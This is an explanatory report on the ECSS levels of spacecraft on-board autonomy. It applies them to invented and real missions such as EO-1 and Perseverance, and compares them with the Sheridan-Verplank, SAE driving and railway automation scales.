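| A schedule large enough for the autonomy period | Danger to the spacecraft if its autonomy isn't ensured |
| Event-action | Autonomy may fall short of the mission's goals |

According to ECSS's marks, giving up F2 could affect the spacecraft's safety as well as its output. The four failure recovery requirements applied only at F2, and ECSS marked three of them as affecting safety. It marked the two requirements on returning to normal operations only for their effects on the mission and its operations.

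The guide wasn't fully consistent. For schedule capacity, ECSS warned of danger to the spacecraft in the comment but marked only the effect on operations, so a team that read just the marks would have missed the warning.

ECSS made so many changes in the 2025 revision that it put the new requirements in a database module with no links to the previous version. Projects using the revision can still consult the old guide, but they have to match the requirements by hand.

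*Generic Operations Interface Requirements Document (GOIRD)*, a set of slides from an ESA workshop (Clerigo, 2019), describes another starting point for ESA projects. Each mission used to adapt the requirements of an earlier one, and lessons didn't always spread. Since July 2019, projects have had a generic set of requirements to start from. They change only what is specific to the mission, record each change, and fill in the mission constants and the size of functions such as the schedule. By late 2019, the asteroid mission Hera, the orbiter for Mars Sample Return and several proposed Earth observation missions had used the generic set.

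The generic set includes one selection of packet services for all future ESA missions, and Clerigo mentions both the on-board schedule and control procedures. An ESA project therefore probably starts with many of the E2 and E3 functions and has to decide which to remove and how much to use the rest.

### Which levels go together?

ISO notes that a spacecraft's routine level doesn't imply the contingency level with the same number. ECSS doesn't discuss combinations of levels. Its three 2008 scales allow 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, and the definitions rule out none. The following analysis of which combinations are useful is not in either standard.

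#### F2 without a stored plan

At F2, the spacecraft has to resume normal operations after a fault, but at E1 it has no stored plan to resume. Whether this matters depends on what its normal operations are. E1 and F2 suit a television satellite well because it only has to keep relaying signals, which it can do after switching to a backup receiver.

An E1 camera satellite can switch to a backup star tracker and point at the ground again, but it must then wait for a telecommand before taking another picture. It has restored its configuration but not its output, so it meets only part of F2.

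An E2 satellite may resume its plan in the wrong place after a fault. Suppose a fault suspends the volcano schedule at 10:08 and the satellite recovers at 10:13:30. The telecommands to turn and to switch on the camera have lapsed, and the next one is to take a picture, but the camera is off. A satellite with both E2 and F2 therefore needs a rule for resuming the plan, such as skipping to the next complete operation.

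#### E4 with little storage

A planner at E4 doesn't need an archive of mission data, so it can run on a D1 spacecraft. But a D1 spacecraft loses any picture it can't send down immediately, so a planner with a correct model would schedule pictures only during contact with the ground.

E4 and D1 could still suit a satellite in continuous contact, or one that searches for forest fires and produces only short alerts, which it could store as event reports.

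#### Other mixed combinations

E1 and D2 work for an instrument that needs no commands, such as a magnetometer that measures the magnetic field continuously. E4 and F1 make sense near the Earth, where operators can restart the planner within a day or so of a serious fault. A serious fault during a long gap in contact might leave the same spacecraft idle for weeks, with its planner unused.

The scales are therefore independent by definition, but what a mission produces and how often it has contact link them in practice.

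### Two missions worked through

Two invented missions, a farm-imaging satellite and an asteroid probe, lead to different choices. The fault levels are in the 2008 terms.

| Choice | Farm imager | Asteroid probe |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | E2 | E3 |
| Data | D2, 870 Gbit | D2, 159 Gbit |
| Faults | F1 | F2 for listed failures, otherwise F1 |
| NOM_OPS_PER and SAFE_TIME | 4 days | 24 days |

#### A farm imager in low orbit

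A company wants to use a satellite to photograph 60 farms a day for three years. The satellite passes within range of a station near the North Pole on most of its 15 daily orbits, and the company plans to buy six eight-minute passes a day, at most five hours apart. The station runs automatically, but operators work only from 08:00 to 17:00 on weekdays.

The satellite has only 48 minutes of contact a day, all of it near the pole, where there are no farms. It therefore can't use level E1, which relies on real-time control from the ground for normal operations.

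The choice between E2 and E3 depends on cloud, which spoils half the pictures. A pass has six usable minutes at 150 Mbit/s, enough for 54 Gbit, so six passes can carry 40 pictures of 8 Gbit each. The company could add a cloud rule, as at E3, or buy more passes.

| Option | Pictures sent per day | Clear pictures per day | Extra cost over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2, six passes | 40 | 20 | None |
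| E3, six passes | 33 | 27 | €1.5 million |
| E2, nine passes | 60 | 30 | €1 million |

The cloud rule cancels 24 of the 30 cloudy pictures, but also 3 clear ones. Extra passes cost €300 each. The company chooses E2 with nine passes, which is cheaper than E3 and delivers more clear pictures. Over seven years the extra passes would cost €2.3 million, so E3 might then be the better choice.

The company next chooses the duration, NOM_OPS_PER. A holiday weekend leaves the control centre empty for 87 hours, from Friday evening to Tuesday morning. Adding a day for a station failure and five hours until the next pass gives 116 hours, so the company initially sets NOM_OPS_PER to five days. With four telecommands per picture and two per pass, the schedule needs 258 entries a day, or 1,290 over the five days.

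The spacecraft the company wants to buy can hold only 1,100 schedule entries. Changing its software would be expensive, so the company puts an operator on duty on holiday Mondays instead. This shortens the longest gap to 92 hours, NOM_OPS_PER to four days, and the schedule to 1,032 entries. In ISO's terms, this is an iteration, because a limit found during design has changed the operations concept.

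The memory can cover a shorter period because the station receives pictures even when no operator is at work. It only has to hold the data collected during a one-day station failure and the wait for the next pass, which together last 29 hours and amount to 580 Gbit. ESA's mission call requires a 50% margin on stored instrument data, which brings the total to 870 Gbit.

Finally, suppose two failures a year need a switch to backup equipment. If the satellite waits for operators, each failure stops imaging for about a day on average, which loses 30 clear pictures. The yearly loss is 60 pictures out of almost 11,000, about half a percent, so F1 is enough. A flood-warning service might decide differently, because a flood could happen on the lost day.

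#### A probe at an asteroid

The probe orbits an asteroid twice as far from the Sun as the Earth is. The asteroid sometimes throws off dust for about 20 minutes. Near conjunction, the probe is 25 light-minutes from the Earth. It spends about 14 days within 3 degrees of the Sun, by the same kind of estimate as for Mars.

At E1, a picture that needs four steps, each confirmed before the next, would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. E2 is enough for the six planned observations a day, but the spacecraft would catch a dust outburst only by luck. Even if operators responded instantly, their telecommand would arrive 50 minutes after the outburst began, by which time the outburst would be over.

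The project therefore chooses E3, which lets a reading from the dust detector start a procedure that photographs the source. E4 would add little, because the team has weeks to write each plan and only one kind of surprise needs a quick response.

The typical deep-space value for NOM_OPS_PER is ten days plus conjunction, which gives 24 days. SAFE_TIME should be at least as long. With five telecommands per observation, the schedule needs 720 entries.

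| Data for 24 days | Gbit |
|---|---|
| Planned observations, 3 Gbit a day | 72 |
| Four outbursts, 5 Gbit each | 20 |
| 50% margin on both | 46 |
| Engineering telemetry at 10 kbit/s | 21 |
| Total | 159 |

If a star tracker failed on the second day of conjunction and the probe waited for help, it would lose 12 days of work, or 72 observations, and miss any outburst in that time. The project requires the probe to switch to a backup and carry on after this and certain other failures. The probe goes into safe mode after a serious power fault, or if the backup doesn't work.

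### Real missions at E2 and E3

The requirements, slides and operations paper below describe functions and durations but do not give ECSS levels, so every level in this table is an inference.

| Mission | Execution | Data | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herschel and Planck | E3 | D2 | F2 for a first failure |
| Solar Orbiter | E2, with some E3 functions | D2 | Not clear |
| Sentinel-3 | E3 | D2 | Closer to F2 for the spacecraft's own equipment, F1 for instruments |

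#### Herschel and Planck

ESA wrote the operations requirements for the space telescopes Herschel and Planck before the first ECSS scale came out. *Herschel/Planck Operations Interface Requirements Document* (Dodsworth and Matussi, 2003) specified that operators would have contact with the spacecraft for only a few hours a day, during which they would collect about 24 hours of stored data and load the schedule for the next period.

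Each spacecraft had to work for 48 hours without contact and without interrupting its science, then survive in safe mode for another seven days. The 48 hours would cover one missed daily contact. "In principle", each also had to recover from a first failure and continue normal operations.

The schedule would start control procedures that could test readings and choose between branches. Events could also trigger telecommands. These functions suggest E3, even though the ground planned the observations. Dodsworth and Matussi also required the spacecraft to keep event reports if the main memory was unavailable, which is in effect a D1 fallback on a D2 spacecraft.

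#### Solar Orbiter

ESA's Solar Orbiter follows an elongated orbit around the Sun. According to *SOL Science Operations* (Sánchez, 2013), its data rate varies by a factor of 25, and data may take months to reach the ground. The science centre prepares a conflict-free schedule for the instruments and passes it to the control centre. Execution is therefore mostly E2, and the long delays make D2 storage essential.

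The instruments can also respond to events. Every second, they exchange limited data, including triggers that signal solar events (Sanchez, 2019). One instrument can therefore alert another without waiting for the ground, which is an E3 function.

#### Sentinel-3

The two Sentinel-3 satellites, launched in 2016 and 2018, monitor oceans, land and ice. Their operators at EUMETSAT, the European weather satellite organisation, have increased the automation since launch. *Loosening the reins on Sentinel-3 on-board automation* (Francisco, Rourich and colleagues, 2025) describes the original functions and what the team has built from them.

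The satellites combine several kinds of control. A time-based schedule switches the transmitter on and off for daily passes, and a position-based schedule changes the radar's tracking mode. Events at the boundary between day and night change the modes of other instruments. The satellite usually responds to a fault by switching off the affected instrument, or by switching to the backup if one of the satellite's own units has failed.

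In Sentinel-3's original design, one event could trigger only one action, and the satellite couldn't wait before acting. The operators found ways around both limits. For example, they can set up a check that always fails, so its repetition count works as a timer and an event is raised when the time is up. They can also chain checks and events to build operations with several steps. Sentinel-3 was probably at E3 from the start, so its level hasn't changed, but the satellites can now do more by themselves.

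Control procedures could do some of this more directly, but the satellites can store only 20 and run three at once. A procedure can also freeze and block one of the three slots until operators abort it. The procedures also create work on the ground. Francisco and colleagues add that the team has to maintain them, track versions and train staff who may not be used to programming.

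## Has any spacecraft operated at the goal-oriented level?

Yes. NASA's Earth Observing-1 (EO-1), an Earth-imaging satellite, revised its own observation plans for more than twelve years. The Perseverance rover has revised its own schedule on Mars since October 2023, and an earlier NASA probe planned its own activities for 35 hours in 1999. European teams have built similar software and tested it on the ground, but they have much less evidence from orbit than NASA does.

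ECSS describes E4 only with the phrase about goal-oriented re-planning, so whether these missions count depends on the test used. A workable test is that the ground sends goals and software on the spacecraft makes the plan or revises it when conditions change. Applying this test to the American missions is retrospective, because ECSS published its first scale in 2005, after the 1999 experiment had ended and EO-1's software had begun operating.

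Two systems come close but fail the second part. NASA's Saturn probe Cassini had a command sequence for entering orbit. If the main engine shut down, the software would switch to the backup engine, restart the sequence and recalculate the rest of the burn. *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent* (Pell, Sawyer and colleagues) explains that the software couldn't write a new sequence, so the method worked only for that event. *Proactive-reactive on-board planning for complete goal-oriented automation* (Maderna and Giordana, 2023) reports that the German system VAMOS reacts to events by choosing among timelines calculated in advance on the ground. Both systems are closer to E3, because people wrote every alternative.

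### Deep Space 1: 35 hours in 1999

NASA launched the probe Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test new technology, including a program called Remote Agent. In the design Pell and colleagues describe, a planner broke goals down into activities and fitted them to the available resources. An executive program turned the activities into commands, and a third program compared the spacecraft's behaviour with a model of its hardware to work out what had failed and how to repair it. If the executive could neither carry out a plan nor repair it, it put the spacecraft in a stable standby state and requested a new plan.

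The flight test began on 17 May 1999. Engineers simulated a camera that wouldn't switch off, and the software wrote a new plan that allowed for the power the camera was using. Less than a day into the test, a real fault occurred when a timing error between two parts of the software kept it from stopping the ion engine it had started. The team paused the test with 70% of its objectives met.

About 3,000 runs on Earth had never produced this error. The team judged that it could continue safely without a fix, and on 21 May the software made another plan and flew the probe for six more hours. The two periods, of 29 and 6 hours, met all the objectives, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999). (JPL is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the mission.)

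In the second period, engineers simulated failures of an electronics unit, a sensor and a thruster. The software restarted the unit, correctly traced the sensor fault to the sensor rather than the device it was measuring, and switched to other thrusters. These responses look more like fault level F2 than E4. The stuck camera is better evidence for E4 because the software responded with a new plan.

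### EO-1: more than twelve years in orbit

The EO-1 satellite flew long enough to show whether a planner is reliable enough for everyday use, which a 35-hour test can't do. The Autonomous Sciencecraft software operated the satellite from 2004 to 2017 and issued about 3 million commands, according to JPL's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb*. Planning software on the ground prepared the observations, and an onboard planner, CASPER, revised them.

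On its project page, JPL explains the process with a volcano, Mount Etna:

1. The ground sends a list of targets as goals.
2. CASPER plans images of the targets, and the satellite photographs Etna.
3. On-board software checks the image for fresh lava.
4. If it finds lava, the satellite sends the image to the ground.
5. If it doesn't, the software adds a new goal, to photograph the next target on the list, and CASPER changes the plan to make room for it.

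The last step meets both parts of the test. An E3 rule could also respond to the absence of lava, but only with a response someone had written beforehand. CASPER worked out which activities were needed for the new image and how they affected the rest of the plan. It could also use observations from earlier orbits to change what the satellite transmitted (Chien et al., 2005).

CASPER was available on EO-1 for years, but on-board science analysis shaped only a small part of what the satellite did. EO-1 took 67,104 images and ran 1,470 science scenarios like the one above, or roughly two a week. About one in six scenarios (257) ended in a positive detection.

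Of the 67,104 images, 5,971 came through a network that linked EO-1 with other satellites and with sensors on the ground. An alert from one of these could lead EO-1 to photograph a volcano or a flood without human involvement. Only part of this was on-board autonomy, because in ECSS terms planning software in a control centre counts as part of the ground segment, even when it runs without an operator.

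The planning system controlled everything EO-1 did except burns that changed its orbit. EO-1 therefore operated at the highest execution level, even though people still controlled the most consequential commands.

### Perseverance: routine use on Mars

On earlier Mars rovers, operators wrote a master sequence that fixed when the rover woke, heated its motors, worked and slept. They included generous margins for cold weather and slow activities. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) reports that activities on the rover Curiosity took on average 28% less time than planned. When activities finished early, the rover sat idle or kept equipment warm for no purpose.

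Since 5 October 2023, Perseverance has used an on-board planner instead. Operators send a list of activities, such as a drive or a set of images, with a priority and a permitted time window for each. They also set constraints, for example that images of the new location must follow the drive. The planner takes the activities in order of priority, schedules each one at a time that satisfies the constraints, and does not move activities it has already scheduled. It also schedules when the rover sleeps and when heating starts.

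If a drive finishes 20 minutes early, a second program can start the next activity sooner or let the rover sleep. If an activity fails or runs very late, the planner builds a new schedule. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that by 25 September 2025 the planner had completed 10,688 scheduling cycles over 656 Martian days, about 16 a day. In that time the rover drove 17.4 kilometres and collected eight rock cores.

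Perseverance's planner fits E4 better than E3, though it is at the modest end of E4. The ground doesn't write the alternative schedules, as it did for VAMOS, and the planner has some choice over what gets done. Operators can mark activities as optional, to run only if enough energy and time are left over. In an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, 96% of these optional activities ran successfully, and they added about 7.7% to the planned work. Under a strict definition of a goal, the planner could still be called an advanced form of E3, because operators name each activity instead of asking for a result and leaving the method to the rover.

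Perseverance is also a rover, and ECSS wrote the scale for spacecraft in general. European researchers have had no difficulty applying it to rovers.

### The European projects

#### From GOAC to ERGO

ESA funded an early European attempt, the Goal-Oriented Autonomous Controller (GOAC). *A Goal-Oriented Autonomous Controller for Space Exploration* describes a three-layer controller that would make plans on board, carry them out and recover when something went wrong. The design combined four existing technologies, including a planning engine and a system for verifying the software, but at that stage it still had to be built and tested.

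GOAC was one of the sources for ERGO, an EU-funded framework for space robots. ERGO is unusual because its developers built the ECSS levels into the software. *The ERGO framework and its use in planetary/orbital scenarios* (Ocón, Colmenero et al., 2018) describes a setting, from E1 to E4, that ground control can change by telecommand.

At E4, a planner called Stellar searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the rover's current state to its goals. It calls the robotic arm's own software to get the time and energy a movement would take, so it doesn't need a model of every joint in the arm. If the rover fails to reach a place on time, Stellar makes a new plan for the remaining goals.

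ERGO can also generate goals. An image-analysis program looks for interesting rocks in wide-angle pictures and can request a close-up. Stellar adds the close-up only if it can find a plan that still meets all the other pending goals.

If Stellar finds no plan, or if hardware fails, the software lowers its own autonomy level and switches planning off, a case the ECSS operability standard does not address. A robot with ERGO therefore has no single execution level. It may drop from E4 to E2 within a day, so a contract would have to specify the highest level available and the conditions for leaving it.

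To prepare for a campaign in the Moroccan desert, the team tested ERGO on SherpaTT, a four-wheeled rover of about 150 kilograms, in two periods at a robotics centre in Bremen.

| Type of test | Run in Bremen | Planned for Morocco |
|---|---|---|
| Normal mission: take a sample, take an image, drive | 7 | 3 |
| Long drive | 1 | 1 |
| Re-planning | 1 | 2 |
| Unplanned science | 0 | 1 |
| Response to faults | 2 | 1 |
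| Change of autonomy level | 4 | 1 |

The team planned to repeat each Moroccan test three or four times. The long drive would represent a 10-kilometre journey on Mars but cover at most one kilometre. In a second scenario, a servicing spacecraft would replace faulty modules on a damaged satellite. The tests would simulate problems such as a missing part or a failed grasp.

The Bremen tests showed that the components worked together, but they included only one test of re-planning and none of unplanned science. ERGO's 2018 results come from preliminary trials on Earth, where engineers could physically reach the rover if something went wrong.

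ADE, a later European rover project, adopted the same four levels. Its page *Autonomy in Space Systems* points out that a more autonomous spacecraft needs more automation on the ground, so improving the planner alone may not improve the mission much.

#### Did the OPS-SAT experiment run in orbit?

OPS-SAT was a small ESA satellite for testing software. *Goal-Oriented Onboard Autonomous Operations* (Silva, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment for it that would clearly qualify as E4. One program identified areas of interest in images, a planner turned users' goals into a schedule, and a third program carried out the schedule with some flexibility in timing.

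In their abstract, they promise first results from simulations and from a demonstration in flight. That suggests at least part of the system ran in orbit in 2020, but the abstract gives no dates, number of plans or duration, and researchers often write conference abstracts before they finish the work. The experiment may have run for minutes or for weeks, so the abstract isn't evidence of regular service. OPS-SAT was also a shared laboratory, on which 134 teams ran 285 experiments between 2019 and 2024, according to Marszk, Oerther and colleagues.

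Another OPS-SAT program, SmartCam, definitely flew. Its developers call it ESA's first use of artificial intelligence for planning and scheduling on board a flying mission. Silva and colleagues make an overlapping claim for their own experiment. *OPS-SAT SmartCam* describes software that took a picture when the satellite was above an area of interest, then classified the picture to decide which data to send first. Triggering pictures by position and sorting them with a classifier is E3, unless the software also weighed competing targets against each other.

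#### Where Europe stood in 2026

In the May 2026 presentation *Current and future developments of on-board autonomy in GNC systems at ESA*, Casasco, who heads an ESA section for guidance, navigation and control, rated the maturity of on-board mission planning as still low and called it a gap for Europe to close. The presentation cites EO-1, an American satellite whose mission had ended nine years earlier, as flight experience of planning that responds to unexpected science.

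ESA has studies under way, including one for EnVision, a planned Venus orbiter that will lower its orbit by dipping repeatedly into the atmosphere. On a similar mission at Mars, planning and monitoring these passes kept the ground team very busy. In the EnVision study, on-board software predicts the next pass, chooses manoeuvres that keep the lowest point of the orbit within set limits, and writes its own telecommand sequences. It could do this for seven to nine days without the ground. The software would come close to E4 and, unlike EO-1's planner, would control the engine.

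Commercial developers may fly a complete planner sooner. The Italian company AIKO tested parts of one in orbit between 2023 and 2026 and expects to demonstrate the whole system in 2027, according to *Onboard Planning and Scheduling for Autonomous Satellite Operations Towards Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Maderna and Morgese, 2026). Its planner takes requests for particular images and standing goals such as keeping the battery charged. It leaves slack in the timing so that small delays don't require a new plan.

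### Why clever software isn't always E4

Casasco distinguishes autonomy from AI ("AUTONOMY ≠ AI"). A neural network that detects clouds labels an image, and other software determines what happens next. If the label triggers a stored rule, such as "delete cloudy pictures", the satellite is at E3. If a planner uses the label to choose among several targets and rebuild the schedule, the satellite may be at E4.

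EO-1 used a machine-learning classifier to sort parts of its images into snow, water, ice, land and cloud, and separate software, CASPER, for planning. E4 doesn't require machine learning. Perseverance's planner reaches that level by following a fixed procedure that programmers wrote.

Learned software can also control a spacecraft directly without planning anything. Universe Magazine reports in *Artificial intelligence controls satellite orientation in orbit for the first time* that a team at the University of Würzburg tested an AI controller that turned a satellite in orbit. The controller computed how to reach a given orientation. Operators could separately choose that orientation, and what to photograph from it, using an ordinary E2 schedule.

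The same applies to navigation. ESA's asteroid probe Hera can use its own estimate of its position to keep a camera pointed at the asteroid and to correct manoeuvres that the ground has commanded. Ramses, a planned mission to the asteroid Apophis, will need to navigate by itself after only a week of checks under ground control, because its manoeuvres will come too often for operators to handle each one. These autonomous functions are demanding, but they follow a course that serves the ground's plan and don't decide which observations the mission should make.

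Formation flying is similar. The two spacecraft of ESA's Proba-3 mission measure their relative position and fire thrusters to keep the formation the mission requires. Holding them in line is harder than following many E4 plans, but it involves no choice between goals.

Some recent flights are harder to classify. JPL and its partners began flying the FAME project in late 2024, with plans for three years of tests and up to 50 spacecraft and other sensors. The functions Chien lists include dynamic targeting, in which a satellite uses its own data to decide where to point next, as well as spacecraft alerting one another and dividing observations among themselves. Dynamic targeting can be E3 or E4. A satellite that merely skips a cloudy target is following a rule, as at E3, but one that compares the remaining targets and re-plans around the best of them meets the E4 test.

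The execution level also depends on where the planning happens. On its 1,707th and 1,709th Martian days, Perseverance drove routes planned by a generative AI model. The model identified hazards from orbital images and slope data, work that human drivers had done for 28 years, according to *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI* reports that JPL used Anthropic's Claude. Claude planned the routes on Earth and JPL then sent them to the rover, so replacing the human planner with an AI model didn't raise the rover's execution level.

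### Why is routine E4 so rare?

Small satellites still mostly follow plans that operators upload with a time for each command, and Schwarz et al. (2022) call highly autonomous functions rare in space. One common explanation is that planners are hard to test. An engineer can check a stored plan line by line, but ADE notes that nobody knows beforehand exactly which commands a goal will produce, because they depend on conditions the spacecraft hasn't met yet. For example, testing missed a timing error in Remote Agent.

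The Perseverance team showed that the problem is manageable, but it took years of work. They chose a simple scheduling method partly so that they could prove the planner would always finish. They then checked 154 requirements in 32 sets of tests, many of them based on plans the rover had already carried out on Mars. Development began in 2016 and regular use in 2023, after more than 150 staff had taken training sessions. A large Mars mission can spend seven years on this work, but the farm-imaging company from the earlier example couldn't, and its satellite gains little from re-planning.

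Weak computers are a less convincing reason. Perseverance's processor runs at 133 megahertz, and the planner has to share it with other software. The simple scheduling method works within this limit by not searching for the best possible schedule. Ocón and colleagues also found that spacecraft planning problems are easier than theory suggests, because a spacecraft has few real choices at any moment. EO-1's computer ran a planner for years, even though it was too slow for routine use of some image analysis methods.

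Experience may matter more than either. The two long-running American systems came from the same laboratory and share several developers, including Chien. The Perseverance team could use what those developers learned on EO-1, whereas European developers have had no comparable mission to learn from.

Operators also have to trust the planner enough to leave it on. Perseverance's record should help. Chien reports very few anomalies in almost two years, none of which made the team go back to the old master sequences. The team did use them for solar conjunction, when the rover receives no new commands and a planner might seem most useful. Chien gives no reason, but predictability may explain the choice. A fixed sequence wastes time and energy, but operators know in advance what it will do, and they can't step in during conjunction if a planner does something unexpected.

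## How does the scale compare with automation levels in other fields?

Engineers have created automation scales for undersea robots, cars, trains, aircraft, surgical robots and, more recently, AI agents. Many have numbered levels like those of ECSS, but the numbers aren't equivalent because the scales measure different things. A level may describe who decides what the machine does, who approves it, who takes over after a failure, under what conditions the machine can work, or for how long. The ECSS execution levels describe only who decides. ECSS sets durations separately, through mission constants, and until 2025 it also graded the response to faults separately.

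### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remote-controlled undersea vehicles. As in spaceflight, the operators cannot reach the machine and have only a limited link to it. Sheridan and Verplank's scale has ten levels, which describe how a person and a computer divide up one decision.

| Level | Who does what |
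|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, up to handing it to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer finds the options |
| 3 | The computer finds the options and suggests one |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it |
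| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the person |
| 10 | The computer also decides whether to do the job at all |

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when an operator doesn't answer. Suppose the volcano satellite detects cloud at 10:08 and proposes to take a radar image at 10:14. At level 5 it takes the image only if an operator approves, while at level 6 it takes the image unless an operator refuses. Operators have much the same control either way while the satellite is in contact. Out of contact, a level 5 satellite can't use the radar, and a level 6 satellite behaves like one at level 7.

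The ECSS execution levels don't distinguish between a planner that waits for the ground to approve every plan and one that acts immediately. Both provide the goal-oriented re-planning that defines E4. Only the ECSS definition of autonomy separates them, because a planner that has to wait can't manage operations without the ground.

ECSS uses operator approval in one place, for the automatic thruster firings that slow a spacecraft's spinning wheels. Operators approve these firings in advance, as a class, which doesn't fit the ten levels well because they describe one decision at a time.

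Levels 7 and above differ mainly in what the computer tells the person. ECSS requires a spacecraft to report every autonomous action of operational significance, whatever its execution level, so a spacecraft that meets the standard can't go above level 7 for those actions.

### Four functions in place of one job

A single number for the whole job doesn't show which parts the computer does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Each function can have its own level of automation. For the volcano picture, the work divides as follows.

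| Function | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire: look for cloud | Operators | Nobody | Satellite | Satellite |
| Analyse: is the crater hidden? | Operators | Nobody | Satellite, using the ground's 60% limit | Satellite |
| Decide: camera, radar or neither | Operators | Planners on the ground, the day before | Satellite, using the ground's rule | On-board planner |
| Act: release the commands | Operators | Satellite | Satellite | Satellite |

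The step from E1 to E2 moves only the last function onto the spacecraft, but it also removes the first two, so nobody checks for cloud at 10:14. Parasuraman and colleagues warned of this kind of effect, writing that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". People forecast the weather at E2 instead of watching it, and at E3 they choose a threshold and maintain a rule.

The model can also distinguish between satellites that ECSS puts at the same level. Suppose a satellite has excellent software for recognising cloud, but only reports the result to operators, who choose the instrument. Under the model, its analysis is highly automated but its decisions aren't automated at all. ECSS would put it at E1, along with a satellite without the software.

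Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model as a design tool. The designer picks a level for each function and considers how it will affect people's workload, awareness of the situation and skills. The designer then considers the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. The resulting machine can gather and analyse information by itself but leave risky decisions to people. ECSS gives no comparable method for choosing an execution level.

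### SAE's levels for cars

The best-known levels today are the six for cars, numbered 0 to 5, in standard J3016 from the engineering body SAE International. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), came out in September 2026. It added short descriptions meant to make the differences between levels clearer, but SAE warns that these aren't the definitions. The descriptions in the table follow this edition, and the last two columns follow the fuller text of the previous one, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

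| Level | Short description | Who takes over after a failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Support for steering or speed, with constant supervision by the driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Support for steering and speed, with constant supervision by the driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Automated driving, with a person needed after an alert or an evident malfunction | A person who is ready to drive | Limited |
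| 4 | Automated driving, with no person needed to reduce risk | The system | Limited |
| 5 | Automated driving wherever people can drive | The system | Unlimited |

The levels cover what SAE calls the dynamic driving task: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to events and planning manoeuvres. The task excludes choosing where to go and when to leave.

A level applies to a feature, not to the whole car. One car may have Level 1 cruise control and a Level 3 feature for traffic jams, and its level at any moment depends on which is switched on. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do, so a Level 3 feature remains at Level 3 even if the person who should be ready to take over falls asleep. SAE International considers it impossible to specify a set of tests that would prove a feature's level.

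Like the ECSS levels, SAE's are descriptive. *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), an SAE International interview, compares the standard to a constitution, with other groups writing more specific definitions that fit it. The standard has also grown since its first edition in 2014. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) describes how it began as a common vocabulary for engineers and came to include the human roles in automated driving.

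#### Who takes over after a failure

SAE's term for taking over is "fallback". If a radar fails on a Level 3 car, the system alerts the person in the driver's seat and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person then drives on or stops the car. At Level 4, the system must be able to bring the car by itself to a "minimal risk condition", which means a stable stop, for example on the hard shoulder.

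Safe mode is a spacecraft's nearest equivalent to a car pulling over. ECSS requires every spacecraft to reach it without help, so even an E1 spacecraft has the kind of fallback that SAE J3016 requires only from Level 4 up. J3016 has no level for a car that a person drives manually but that can always park itself.

The old fault level F2 required more after a system failure than any SAE level does. An F2 spacecraft had to resume operations, whereas even a Level 5 car only has to stop safely.

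The two standards also differ on switching automation off. At SAE Levels 1 to 3, the system disengages as soon as the user asks. At Levels 4 and 5, it may delay disengaging, for example until it has stopped the car. Under ECSS, the ground has the same right to disable a function at every execution level.

#### Under what conditions

A feature's operational design domain is the set of conditions it was designed for, such as road type, weather, speed and time of day. SAE's examples include a truck that drives itself only in daylight and on set roads between a port and a distribution centre. Of Levels 1 to 5, only Level 5 has no such limits.

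The domain matters because it can make a high level easy to reach. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. SAE therefore says that its numbers are names and that Level 4 isn't "better" than Level 3. To describe a feature properly, a manufacturer has to give both its level and its domain.

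The ECSS execution levels have no equivalent of SAE's operational design domain. "E4" could describe a planner that works in every normal mode or one that works only when the battery is nearly full. A project could follow SAE's practice and write, for example, "E4 for camera and radar targets, in normal mode, with the battery above 40%, for up to three days without contact". For EO-1, such a statement would have excluded burns that changed the orbit.

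### Grades of automation for trains

J3016 excludes vehicles that run only on rails, but urban railways have their own grades of automation, from 0 to 4. At grade 0, the driver runs the train by sight. At grade 1, a driver controls the train, but equipment stops it if, say, it passes a red signal. At grade 2, the train drives itself between stations, but a driver in the cab starts it and handles problems, as on London's Victoria line. Grade 3 trains, such as those on the Docklands Light Railway, have an attendant but no driver in a cab. Grade 4 trains, such as those on line 14 of the Paris Métro, can run with no staff on board.

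These grades mainly record which jobs railway staff still do on the train. They can't distinguish between uncrewed spacecraft, because even an E1 spacecraft has nobody on board. The top grade for trains, grade 4, also has little in common with E4. A grade 4 train controls how it runs to the next station, but it follows a service that people have planned and doesn't assess whether a different station would be more worthwhile.

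### Other scales for spacecraft

#### JPL's eleven levels for the US Air Force

In 1980 the US Air Force began planning satellites that could survive if an enemy or an accident disabled their ground stations. JPL set out the goals in *Goals for Air Force Autonomous Spacecraft* (Marshall, 1981), which called for satellites that could work for 60 days with no loss of performance and for six months with an acceptable loss. The report also included an autonomy scale from 0 to 10, in which each level includes the one below it.

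| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 0 | Responds to commands, but can't store them or control its own pointing |
| 1 | Controls its own pointing and runs stored commands by time |
| 2 | Has backup units, which the ground switches, and can respond to critical mission events |
| 3 | Detects critical faults and enters a safe state |
| 4 | Runs stored command sequences triggered by time or by mission events |
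| 5 | Recovers from foreseen faults without the ground |
| 6 | Writes and checks its own command sequences |
| 7 | Responds to foreseen changes in its surroundings, if necessary by changing orbit |
| 8 | Keeps working despite hidden design errors |
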